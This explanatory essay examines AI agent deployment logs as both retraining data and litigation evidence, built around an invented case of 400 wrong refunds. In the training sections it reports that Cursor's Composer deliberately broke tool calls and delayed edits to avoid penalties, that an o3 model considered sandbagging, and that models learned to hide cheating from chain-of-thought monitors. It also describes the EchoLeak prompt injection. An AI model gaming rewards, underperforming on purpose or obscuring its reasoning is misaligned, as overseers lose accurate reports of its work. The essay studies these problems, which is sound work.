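# AI deployment logs as both training data and legal evidence

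## What is in an agent's deployment log, and who wants it?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as searching databases, sending email, running code or moving money. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of one run, from the instructions through the model's reasoning and its use of other software to the final output. A *deployment log* is the record a company keeps of trajectories from a system in use, together with details such as times and account numbers. Developers can use these logs to improve the next model. After an accident, an injured person can use the same logs in court, often against the company that kept them.

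This file resembles an older record that lawyers already know, the audit log. The Sedona Conference (2020), a legal research institute, defines an audit log in its glossary as a chronological record of system activity that may let someone reconstruct a sequence of events. An agent's log may include written reasoning as well as actions, but it can be less complete because several companies may each hold part of it.

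### One run, 400 wrong refunds

In an invented case, a broadband company owes a $30 credit to every customer who lost service in a March storm. An employee asks the company's billing agent to pay it, but the agent pays 400 people who lost service in a January storm. Ten days later someone notices, and the company takes the money back, which leaves a few bank accounts overdrawn. On day 20, a customer who missed a rent payment as a result writes that she will sue, and on day 40 her lawyer asks for the agent's log.

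A complete log of this run would start with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the company wrote for every session. Here they tell the agent to take names only from the network database and to pay nobody more than $50 without approval. The *user prompt* is next, and it contains the employee's request to refund everyone the storm cut off. The rest of the log interleaves the *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers, with *tool calls*, the agent's requests to other software. The agent queried the network database and got an error. The reasoning after that includes a sentence proposing to use a list left over from January in a shared folder. The log then shows the call that opened the list, the 400 names it returned, the payment order and the payment processor's confirmation.

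The *scaffolding* is the code around the model that assembles prompts, passes tool calls along and applies checks. Its output is also part of the log, in this case a line confirming that every refund was under $50. The final output is a cheerful message to the employee reporting that 400 refunds were paid. The rest of the record consists of timestamps, a session number, the employee's account and the exact version of the model.

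*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists much the same contents and calls for separate records for each component, so that an investigator can tell which one contributed to the accident. In the refund case, the scaffolding worked as its programmers intended. It checked the amounts, but nobody had written a check on the names.

### Who holds which part

Quite possibly nobody has that complete file. The broadband company runs the agent, but another firm developed the model, a third processes the payments, and a fourth may sell the monitoring software. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that an agent's operator can generally see all of its outputs, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. The payment processor would have records of 400 payments but nothing about January's list.

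The chain of thought is the part most likely to be missing from the broadband company's copy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives customers who connect their own software to a model either a summary of the model's reasoning or no reasoning text. It also gives them an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which their software passes back unchanged on the next step. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, describes a similar arrangement in which the customer pays for the reasoning but cannot see it. So the only readable copy of the sentence that explains the refund accident might be the model developer's, if the developer kept one.

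Default settings thin out the customer's copy further. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the manual page for an agent product called Cowork, lists what a customer can export to its own log store:

- the session, the time, the model and the name of the tool;
- whether the tool call succeeded, and any error message;
- whether a person or a preset rule approved the action;
- an identifier that ties every event to the prompt behind it.

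The log always includes the user's email address. It includes the text of prompts and the details of tool calls only if an administrator enables them, and even then the export cuts each string at 512 characters. If the refund agent had passed 400 ten-digit account numbers as one string, the log would contain fewer than fifty of them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a separate tracing feature, which is off by default. When a customer turns it on, Anthropic still redacts prompts and tool content unless the customer asks for them, and the software records a tool's output only if the call succeeded. A failed query like the one that set off the refund accident would leave an error status and no output. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the open logging standard for agents, similarly makes the system prompt and messages optional, though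 it calls for the model's name and the agent's version where they are available.

There are decent reasons for these defaults, including privacy and storage costs. They govern only what customers export, which may be much less than a developer holds on its own servers. Still, a company that never changed the settings could end up with a file that shows 400 payments at 2:02 p.m. and very little about why they were made.

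A monitoring vendor may hold a fuller copy. Grafana Labs' *Data handling and privacy* says its agent-monitoring service stores data that a customer's software sends it, including system prompts, messages, tool calls and tool results. The *retention period*, the time a company keeps a log before deleting it by default, is 30 days for this data. Ezell and colleagues reported the same default at Anthropic in 2025, with up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they ordinarily store nothing. With a 30-day retention period, the log of the refund run would be deleted ten days before the lawyer's request unless someone intervened.

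### What each reader needs

The team that trains the next model wants as many logs as possible. It runs a *retraining pipeline*, which selects, cleans and scores logs and uses them to update a model. To this team the refund run is one example among perhaps a hundred thousand, useful if it has a reliable score and easy to discard if it doesn't. The score may well be wrong, since the final message reports a completed task. The team doesn't want the names in the log, so it can apply *de-identification*, removing or replacing the details that identify a person. This may not make the data anonymous in law. The Sedona Conference's glossary, following European data protection law, reserves "anonymization" for data from which nobody can still identify the individual, and a refund amount, a date and a postcode can be enough to identify one household.

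The training team can also discard runs that broke off halfway or look strange. This is sensible, but it is also a form of *selective retention*, which means keeping only some records in a way that changes what the surviving records show. If only the cleaned set survives, the agent looks more dependable than it was, even if nobody intended that.

A safety researcher would want the strange runs in particular. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a pass or fail mark hides too much, because a coding agent that makes a small syntax error fails just like one that deletes a whole branch of a project. Its examples from test logs include agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. It also describes a case that no score would have revealed, in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about deliberately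 doing badly on a test before it gave an honest answer.

For this kind of work the researcher needs the whole run, including the instructions. Without the system prompt, the agent's use of January's list looks like a bad guess rather than a broken rule. The researcher also needs the exact model and its settings to run the case again, but has much less need for customers' names. Even a full log may not fully explain what the agent did. Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

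Without the log, outsiders may be unable to answer even basic questions about why an agent failed. In 2025 security researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures would need different fixes, but the intermediate prompts and reasoning that could distinguish them were not public.

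The injured customer's lawyer needs this one run rather than a hundred thousand examples, and she needs it unaltered, with her client's name still in it. She also needs to show who held the file from when the software wrote it until she received it. Otherwise, the company can dispute what it proves, or she may suspect that someone altered it. She can check the log against the payment processor's separate record. De-identification, which is harmless to the training team, could remove the link between her client and the accident.

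The other 399 recipients and the employee whose email address is attached to each event may prefer that the company delete the record of the run, since it contains their details. Chan and colleagues point out that agent logs may count as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The customer who is suing needs the log kept for her case but might want it erased once the case ends.

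### When the customer sues

*Discovery*, called disclosure in some countries, is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. The customer's lawyer would use it to request the refund run. The lawyer would probably also request any earlier runs in which the agent had picked up an out-of-date list, since those could show that the company had reason to expect trouble.

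The law imposes a *duty to preserve* so that relevant records remain available for discovery. A company must stop deleting them once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes the duty as covering lawsuits that are pending or reasonably anticipated. The customer's letter on day 20 very likely triggers it. The two sides would probably argue about whether the company should have expected a lawsuit on day 10, when it discovered the mistake.

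To meet the duty, the company issues a *litigation hold*, an internal instruction that Harris Sliwoski's *A Primer On the Duty to Preserve Evidence* explains as a halt to routine document destruction. In the refund case, the hold must reach whoever runs the automatic deletion within ten days, and it must also cover the monitoring vendor's copy.

*Spoliation* is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. Coastal Carolina University's *Spoliation* quotes a definition from a 1999 American case, *West v. Goodyear*, that also includes significant alteration. This is a problem for agent logs because retraining pipelines routinely alter records. If engineers replaced the names in the only copy on day 25, the record of the run would remain, but the proof that this customer was part of it would be lost.

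If the log is missing, a court may allow or instruct the jury to assume that it would have hurt the company. Lawyers call this an *adverse inference*. Jurors might assume, for instance, that the lost reasoning contained a clear sign that the list was the wrong one. American federal courts long disagreed on whether carelessness alone could justify an adverse inference, until a new federal rule changed the law for purely electronic records (*Rule 37(e)*, 2015).

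*Privilege* lets a party to a lawsuit withhold certain material, such as legal advice, from the other side. If the company's lawyer asks an engineer to write a memo on what went wrong so that she can advise on the lawsuit, the memo may be privileged. The log is an ordinary business record, and emailing a copy to the lawyer does not normally make it privileged.

All these people need the same file, and one company keeps it. The broadband company chose what its software would record, how long to keep it, and which runs to strip and pass on for training. It made most of these choices before the accident, for everyday reasons. Now it is the defendant, and each choice affects the evidence against it. The model's developer could be in the same position if the customer sues it as well. Keeping everything forever is also risky. Troutman Pepper Locke warns that over-preservation may conflict with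 laws that require companies to limit the personal information they hold. Ezell and colleagues would have companies store complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an investigation requires, but they acknowledge that uncertainty about liability can discourage thorough reporting.

### Three kinds of log

The available evidence about this conflict comes from three rather different sorts of record.

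*Consumer chats* are conversations between members of the public and a chatbot. The developer usually runs the service itself, so it can hold the entire exchange, including reasoning that the user never saw. There are enormous numbers of these chats and their contents are often intimate, so privacy is the most serious issue. They may include few or no tool calls. Users sometimes help to locate a failure. According to Ezell and colleagues, someone who reports a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation number, which the company can use to find the relevant log.

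*Customers' agent sessions* are runs in which a business uses an agent on its own systems, as in the refund case. They have the most tool calls and the most scattered records, and they may be off limits for training. Chan and colleagues found that developers increasingly promised business customers not to train on their data. Some offered to keep no logs at all, though Google still stored data for 72 hours under its version of that promise. These logs can therefore be important evidence even if they are never used to train a model.

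The third sort of log comes from a laboratory's *internal test runs*. Chan and colleagues count an agent as deployed even if only its developer uses it, so records of internal use count as deployment logs. The customers in these tests are often fictional. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, studied logs from τ-Bench Airline, which tests an airline's agent with simulated travelers. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated the agents' reliability, measured as success on all five attempts, by nearly 50%. The laboratory can keep every part of such a run, including the agent's raw reasoning, and can usually train on it without asking anyone. When the customers are fictional, there is also no customer to request deletion or hire a lawyer. But if the test stays inside the laboratory, outsiders may never learn that there is a log to request.

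## How do logs become training data, and how does training change later logs?

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, retrains its own model, Composer, on customers' sessions. Composer edits code and runs commands at a programmer's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this process, a kind of *reinforcement learning*, in which trainers give a model's behavior scores, called rewards, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Most of this training for coding models happens in simulated environments. Cursor uses those too, but its engineers find a programmer's computer much easier to simulate than the programmer, so they also train on real people's reactions.

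### A new version every five hours

Each cycle has five steps:

1. Software inside the programming tool records how users react to what Composer did.
2. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these sessions and convert the reactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and applies the change.
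4. The updated model goes through a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse. One of them is CursorBench, whose tasks come from sessions of Cursor's own engineers, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, called a *checkpoint*, and begins collecting the sessions it produces.

This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. The speed matters because Jackson and colleagues want each batch of sessions to come from the version of the model they are about to adjust. Training on an older version's sessions is harder and increases the risk of reinforcing a behavior past the point where it helps.

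Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%.

These gains are modest, and Cursor gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error. The first two figures measure reactions rather than correctness, since an edit can stay in the code because nobody has noticed that it is wrong. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but the refund accident took ten days to discover. A pipeline like Cursor's could have treated the employee's silence as satisfaction, rewarded the run, and released as many as 48 newer checkpoints before anyone knew about the mistake. The law of evidence determines whether the company must preserve the checkpoint that was live at 2:02 that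 afternoon.

### How discarding failures rewarded them

Composer sometimes writes a tool call in the wrong format, so the software can't execute it. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward.

Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but simple arithmetic can produce the same behavior without any intention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run earns +1 if the user keeps the edit and −1 if the user rejects it. Half of 1,000 tasks are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 20% right. The average reward for an honest attempt at a hard task is

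(0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × −1) = −0.6.

The pipeline discards any example with a broken call. In the simplest form of this training, that has the same effect as a reward of zero, which is better than −0.6. Training makes honest attempts at hard tasks less likely because they usually end in a penalty. The probabilities of the model's possible actions must add up to one, so something else must become more likely, and no penalty ever makes the broken call less likely. The same holds for every task on which the model's chance of success is below 50%. Many training methods first subtract an average reward, but the incentive to make broken calls remains if that average covers easy and hard tasks together.

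If the model ends up breaking its call on every hard task, the data look excellent:

| | Model attempts every task | Model breaks its calls on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 550 | 450 |
| Runs kept for training | 1,000 | 500 |
| Success rate in the kept runs | 55% | 90% |
| Average reward in the kept runs | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Users get 100 fewer tasks done, but the success rate in the kept runs rises from 55% to 90%. An engineer or expert witness who saw only those runs would conclude that the agent had improved greatly. This is selective retention, but here the filter has changed the agent's behavior as well as the record of it.

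Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. If a broken call scores −1 in the example, a real attempt at a hard task, which scores −0.6 on average, is again the better choice. It is better whenever the model has any chance of success.

Composer also found a subtler way to avoid penalties. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it earned no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which would have looked considerate in the logs. Cursor couldn't simply penalize questions, because a good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward counteracted this delaying, and the share of sessions with edits would have dropped steeply if the engineers hadn't noticed and changed the formula.

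Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but a programmer who needed working code will complain, so each attempted cheat becomes in effect "a bug report." This argument is reasonable for failures that users can see and that stay in the data, but it is less reassuring about the broken calls, which had dropped out of the training data.

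### Which runs can a trainer safely drop?

Keeping everything would be a mistake too, because some failures aren't the model's fault. *iCoder-27B* (2026), an account of how an AI agent led the development of a coding model, describes runs in which the testing software failed before evaluating the model's answer because files were missing or the programming tools didn't match. Scoring these runs as −1 would have steered the model away from whatever it had written. The agent excluded them from the update and averaged over only the valid runs.

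Runs that stop halfway are harder to classify. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, describes a common setting that ignores any run cut off at a length limit. The setting usually removes a few runs, but in this case many of the good runs were long, so it discarded most of each batch. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, and too few were left to compare. The reward stopped rising, and the usual metrics didn't explain why. Raising the limit fixed the problem by letting the long runs finish.

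Elsewhere, most long runs are bad. In *iCoder-27B*, the average reward fell from about 0.27 for the shortest responses to about 0.02 for those near the length limit. Filtering out the longest runs would have raised the apparent success rate without improving the model. In small trials, Cursor's researchers saw no benefit from ignoring overlong runs, and they kept them when they trained Composer 2.

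*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), on training research agents, leaves certain defective runs out of the update but includes their scores in the average used to judge the other attempts. Even so, after about 40 training steps, small models often began producing large numbers of malformed tool calls, which crashed the training. The researchers then ended any run with such calls immediately and treated it as a format violation. The failure looks a lot like what happened to Composer, though the cause may have been different.

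A trainer also has to decide what to do with runs that succeeded by cheating, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. Findings on whether to remove them seem to conflict. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed every cheating example before a 7-billion-parameter model learned by imitation, and cheating stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained a very small model in six environments with monitors that could detect only certain kinds of cheating. When detected cheating was penalized or filtered out, the model continued to cheat, almost exclusively in ways that the monitors missed.

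The difference probably depends on how much cheating the trainers could detect. *Countdown-Code* could identify every cheating example and filtered them once, in advance. When a monitor that misses some cheating is used throughout training, the training selects for whatever the monitor misses. Companies that train on real sessions are usually closer to the second case, since they can't tell which satisfied users have overlooked a mistake. Their later logs may contain fewer recognizable violations partly because the remaining ones look like ordinary work.

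Flagged runs can also be useful if the company keeps them. The gradient-routing researchers trained the cheating into a detachable part of the network and then removed that part. In one test, the model cheated in up to 38% of runs before the removal and in nearly none afterward.

### Which logs survive long enough?

The developers' terms determine which sessions a pipeline can use, and for how long. Anthropic explains its consumer rules in *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and Google in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). For coding tools, Cursor publishes a *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, and GitHub announced new Copilot terms in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

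| Consumer or individual service | Ordinary retention | Use in training | What may last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | If the user allows it; de-identified data for up to 5 years | Flagged chats for up to 2 years and their safety classification scores for up to 7; feedback for 5 years |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | If the user allows it | Copies already de-identified; data needed for security or legal reasons |
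| Gemini | 18 months, which the user can change; 72 hours with the activity setting off | If the activity setting is on, or the user sends feedback | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to 3 years |
| Cursor | No period stated | If the user turns Privacy Mode off | Prompts that trigger abuse detectors |
| GitHub Copilot | No period stated | Since April 24, 2026, unless the user opts out | No period stated |

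GitHub wants much the same signals as Cursor, including which suggestions a programmer accepted or changed. It excludes private code "at rest" but may train on private code that Copilot processes during use. The company reports that training on sessions from Microsoft employees had already increased how often users accept suggestions.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) extended retention to five years for people who allow training and left it at 30 days for those who don't. OpenAI ties retention to consent less directly. ConductAtlas, a third-party archive of company terms, quotes an OpenAI privacy policy in which the exception for de-identified copies depends on the user's permission.

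This kind of rule can distort the record even if the company never looks at the contents. In an invented example, 600 of a service's 1,000 users allow training. They mostly ask for recipes and homework help, and 1% of them encounter a serious error. The other 400 refuse because they use the service for medical and legal problems, and 4% of them encounter one. Overall, there are 22 serious errors, a rate of 2.2%. Two months later the company has deleted the chats of everyone who refused, and the remaining record contains 6 errors among 600 users, or 1%. In reality, the people who refuse might have fewer errors, but there is no particular reason to expect the two groups to be alike, and the company may no longer have the data to check.

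The exceptions also distort the record. Flagged chats are kept longer, so the surviving data have too many cases that an automated system recognized as abuse. Chats with feedback are also kept longer, and those involve something a user noticed. The refund run would have had neither a flag nor a complaint for its first ten days, and most of these terms keep logs of such unnoticed failures for the shortest time.

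Business sessions mostly stay out of training. OpenAI hasn't trained on API data by default since March 2023, GitHub excludes data from its Business and Enterprise plans, and Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Excluding these sessions protects confidential material, but it also means models learn relatively little from sessions in which agents handle other companies' money and systems.

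The usual retention period for business logs is 30 days, but some logs are kept much longer. Anthropic generally applies the 30-day period to its programming interface, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*. But its *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions that run on a business user's own machine. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Its agents service stores working data until the customer deletes it and isn't eligible for *zero data retention*, the developers' name for agreements to store nothing.

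Zero retention became harder to get in 2026. Starting with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention even for customers who had previously had none. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a sophisticated attacker can spread an attack across many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and discarding it immediately isn't enough. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the company expected the decision to be unpopular and admitted that it could hurt the business. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the requirement also applies when customers use the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

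Both companies then looked for a compromise. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a system that sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts. The data stay on the customer's infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also let customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated monitoring can check them. If the broadband company used either system, it could hold the main copy of the refund log itself, and its lawyers would have to find the log in the company's own records.

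### What deletion cannot undo

A user who deletes a chat with Claude stops Anthropic from using it to train future models. The deletion doesn't affect models already trained or training runs already in progress, because the company can't simply erase a chat from a model. Each batch of training examples slightly changes an enormous number of weights, and later batches change the same weights again, so no single entry in the finished model corresponds to the chat. Privacy law determines whether a court or regulator can order a company to delete the model itself.

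At Cursor's pace, a session could affect a released model the same day. If the refund agent learned this way, deleting logs after 30 days would remove the record of the January list but not any habit the run had reinforced. The customer's lawyer would be worst off, because she couldn't normally reconstruct the run from the weights.

### When training makes reasoning less revealing

Training can also change what a model writes in its chain of thought. A developer who finds the sentence about January's list might want to penalize it because it describes a broken rule. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned in 2025 that heavily penalizing such sentences can teach a model to keep misbehaving without writing about it.

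*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) tested the idea in three settings covering mathematics, formal proof and programming. A monitor read the model's reasoning to detect cheating. In two of the settings, the reasoning became less revealing even though the researchers rewarded only success at the task. When they also rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, the monitor became less accurate in all three. Cheating still increased, though more slowly, and the model learned to obscure it. So a company can make its logs less informative even if it never grades the reasoning, and grading it may make the problem worse.

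The same researchers avoided this damage by adding a reward based on mutual information, a statistical measure of how much the reasoning reveals about the output. The reward kept the reasoning readable to the monitor and prevented the cheating.

A model's reasoning can also appear outside the log's reasoning field. While training Composer 2, Cursor's researchers noticed the model writing long chains of thought in code comments, which an investigator who read only the reasoning field would have missed. The researchers sometimes add rewards to correct habits like this.

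Large developers have accidentally put training pressure on their models' reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* discusses a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed less than 0.01% of samples near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Anthropic disclosed both. A commenter on the article objected that the larger error may have had no effect, because it involved office work, computer use and some science tasks, where only the result should matter. The reply was that a grading model will naturally lower the score if it reads a stated plan to cheat.

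OpenAI reported a similar error in 2026. The affected graders had scored 1.5% of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores, and that its general measure of how well a monitor can read the model stayed fairly constant. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed and thought that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern.

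The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked it down only in those runs, that would be about 15 runs in a million. This is too few to change a general measure, but there was so much training that the model might still have learned to leave such statements out. The reviewer put the chance of this at perhaps 3%. Redwood Research also notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a later model could inherit uninformative reasoning.

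For a court, this mostly weakens clean reasoning as a defense. Suppose an agent broke a rule in 100 runs and didn't in another 100, and its reasoning mentions the violation in 80 of the rule-breaking runs and never in the others. Of the 120 runs with clean reasoning, 20 broke a rule, or 17%. If training reduces the 80 mentions to 20, there are 180 runs with clean reasoning, and 80 of them broke a rule, or 44%. An admission is as damaging as before, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the agent followed the rule, and a lawyer would need to know how the company trained the model to work out how much weaker.

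Some of this is easy to check. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward system received. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 4,000, but the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Engineers can also alter only the reasoning in many runs and see whether the scores change. OpenAI found its own error after it built an automatic detector for the problem and searched its past training runs.

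## What does a company gain or lose by keeping a record of failure?

*Deterring Discovery-Driven Data Deletion* (Sockwell, 2014), an article by a law student, describes a hypothetical executive deciding whether to delete old emails. She compares their usefulness with the cost of storing and searching them and decides to keep them. Then she remembers that anyone who sues the company could obtain them in discovery, and she deletes them.

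Sockwell argues that cheap storage has made this second thought more important. Filing cabinets were once so expensive that companies threw letters away without considering lawsuits. The costs of storing, managing and producing documents have since fallen, but the cost of litigation has not. An AI company can also train a model on a log before deleting it, an option the executive lacked.

### A model of the choice

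The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. For a single record, let

- V be its value for training;
- C be the cost of storing it and of the exposure that comes with it, such as the risk of a leak;
- q be the chance that a lawsuit reaches it;
- L be the liability it adds if the company has to produce it, which is negative if the record helps the defense;
- D be the penalty the company can expect if the lawsuit comes and the record is missing;
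- a be the share of V that the company captures by training on the record and then deleting it.

Keeping the record is worth V − C − qL. Training on it and then deleting it is worth aV − qD. Keeping is therefore the better choice when

(1 − a)V + q(D − L) > C.

Suppose a record of failure is worth $500 to a company, costs $10 to keep, and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending up in a lawsuit, where it would add $1 million to the company's liability. The expected liability is $1,000, so keeping the record is worth 500 − 10 − 1,000 = −$510. If the company deletes the record without training on it, the only cost is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a penalty for the deletion, so keeping the record is better only if that penalty would exceed $510,000. If training captures 90% of the record's value first, deletion earns the company $450 before any penalty, and the penalty would have to exceed $960,000.

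| Share of value captured before deletion (a) | Value lost by deleting, after costs | Penalty needed to save a record with L = $1 million | With no penalty, the company keeps only records with L below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $490 | $510,000 | $490,000 |
| 0.5 | $240 | $760,000 | $240,000 |
| 0.9 | $40 | $960,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.99 | −$5 | $1,005,000 | −$5,000 |

The more value training extracts from a record, the less commercial reason the company has to keep the original. If the company deletes a record without training on it, it loses $490 of value after costs, which offsets almost half of the expected liability. After training at a = 0.9, only $40 is left to offset it. The penalty needed to deter deletion rises sharply because the company loses the remaining value every time it deletes such a record but faces the penalty only once in a thousand times. At a = 0.99, even a penalty equal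 to the full liability is too small to deter deletion.

The real value of *a* probably varies widely. A pipeline like Cursor's, which prefers sessions from the current version of the model, may get most of what it can from a session within hours, so *a* would be close to 1. The value is lower for a failure that engineers want to study for months, though they may still be able to turn it into a permanent test and delete the log.

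This changes one of Sockwell's main arguments. He compares the legal cost of keeping records to a tax so high that people give up the taxed activity, which leaves the government with no revenue and the public without the activity. Deleting an email likewise leaves the plaintiff without evidence and the company without a useful record. But in the example, a company that trains on its logs before deleting them loses only $40, so it has much less reason to want different rules, even though the plaintiff still loses all the evidence.

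Sockwell also points out that if a company avoids a $1 million settlement, a plaintiff loses the same $1 million, so society gains nothing. That is true of the payment itself, but the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to prevent accidents.

### Which records survive

Suppose the refund log showed the employee telling the agent to use January's list. If the customer sued the model's developer, the developer would want this record. If L is −$1 million, keeping the log is worth 500 − 10 + 1,000 = $1,490, while training on it and deleting it is worth at most $450 when a is 0.9. The developer would keep it even if there were no penalty for losing it. A developer that applied this calculation to each log separately would keep this one and might delete a log in which the agent chose the list itself, so the surviving logs would be genuine but selectively retained.

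Penalties can make this worse if they don't depend on what the missing record contained. Suppose D is $300,000 for any missing record and a is 0.9. The company keeps any record that would add $340,000 or less to its liability and deletes the more damaging ones, so the records of the worst failures are lost.

An adverse inference could solve this problem in principle. If jurors correctly guessed how harmful the missing record was, D would equal L, and keeping the record would be better by $40. But they would have to guess without reading it. Nance argues in *Evidentiary Foul Play* that courts should drastically limit these inferences because they are ambiguous and prejudicial, and because punishing pretrial misconduct is the judge's job rather than the jury's.

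Judges can impose large penalties for destroying records. *Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico, 2004) describes a 1984 case in which a vitamin manufacturer sued the retailer GNC for allegedly advertising the manufacturer's products at a discount without stocking enough of them. The court ordered GNC to preserve its purchase, sales and inventory records, but GNC didn't pass the order on to its departments, and the records were destroyed. The court entered judgment against GNC without a trial, dismissed GNC's own claims and made it pay the attorney's fees from the dispute over the records. For a company in that position, D is probably at least as large as L.

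### Penalties that come late

The order to GNC came a year after the lawsuit began. Sanchirico notes that if GNC had destroyed the records during that year, the court couldn't have punished it for disobeying an order, although it might have used its other powers. Before a duty to preserve arises, D is usually close to zero. According to a summary of Sedona Conference guidance on the legal news site Mondaq, organizations with no such duty may decide what to keep based on their business needs. In the model, a company that faces no penalty and captures 90% of a record's value keeps the record only if it expects it to add less than $40,000 in liability.

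Critics of these rules argue that they merely encourage companies to destroy evidence earlier. Sanchirico replies that early destruction is much less useful because the company can't yet tell which records will hurt its case. A manufacturer may have little idea which lawsuits it will face, and plaintiffs are largely free to choose the evidence they rely on. As the trial approaches, it becomes obvious which records matter, and the courts then need penalties to protect them.

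If a record is equally likely to raise or lower the company's liability by $1 million, the expected value of L is zero, and the company keeps the record at a = 0.9 even if there is no penalty for deleting it. Suppose, though, that software reads each log and predicts whether it will raise or lower liability. If deletion would sacrifice the record's whole training value, deleting the logs marked as harmful is worthwhile only if the predictions are right more than 74.5% of the time. If the company can capture 90% of that value first, the threshold falls to 52%.

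A tool that sorts helpful logs from harmful ones only slightly better than a coin flip could therefore defeat the protection that Sanchirico describes. Language models can read logs cheaply, and a company may need little prediction when a log obviously records a failure. His argument is stronger for ordinary runs. A routine refund, for example, could later be used to prove either that the agent was reliable or that it was already using old lists.

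Sanchirico also explains why a moderate penalty could be useful even if it saves no records. Suppose a is 0.9 and a court raises D from $400,000 to $500,000. The company still deletes the log, but the expected cost of each failed run rises by $100, so the company has a stronger reason to prevent failures. If the purpose of trials is to influence everyday behavior, this is a benefit. Once D exceeds $960,000, the company keeps the log, and raising the penalty further has no effect in the model. Critics who see trials mainly as a way to establish what happened would want a penalty high enough to save the evidence. Safety researchers should probably agree with them, because a fine doesn't replace the lost log.

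Like the keep-or-delete model, Sanchirico's analysis assumes a "bad person" who destroys evidence whenever it is profitable and has no ethical objections. He doesn't think everyone behaves this way, but he makes the assumption because a system that ignored the people who do would in effect tax honest litigants to subsidize dishonest ones. He also found no systematic evidence for the widespread impression that tampering is rampant. The model is therefore better at showing when companies would be tempted to destroy records than at predicting how many would do it.

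### What else the model leaves out

Selective deletion can itself prove intent. FindLaw's *Records Retention* discusses a patent case in which an executive at Rambus, a company that designs computer memory, testified that the company had introduced a records-retention policy partly to destroy documents that might be harmful in patent lawsuits. The court found that Rambus had engaged in litigation misconduct. *Record Retention and Preservation Measures* quotes a warning that calling improper destruction a "document retention program" does not make it proper. If a company programmed software to find and delete damaging logs, the software's instructions would show its reasons, and a plaintiff could ask for those too.

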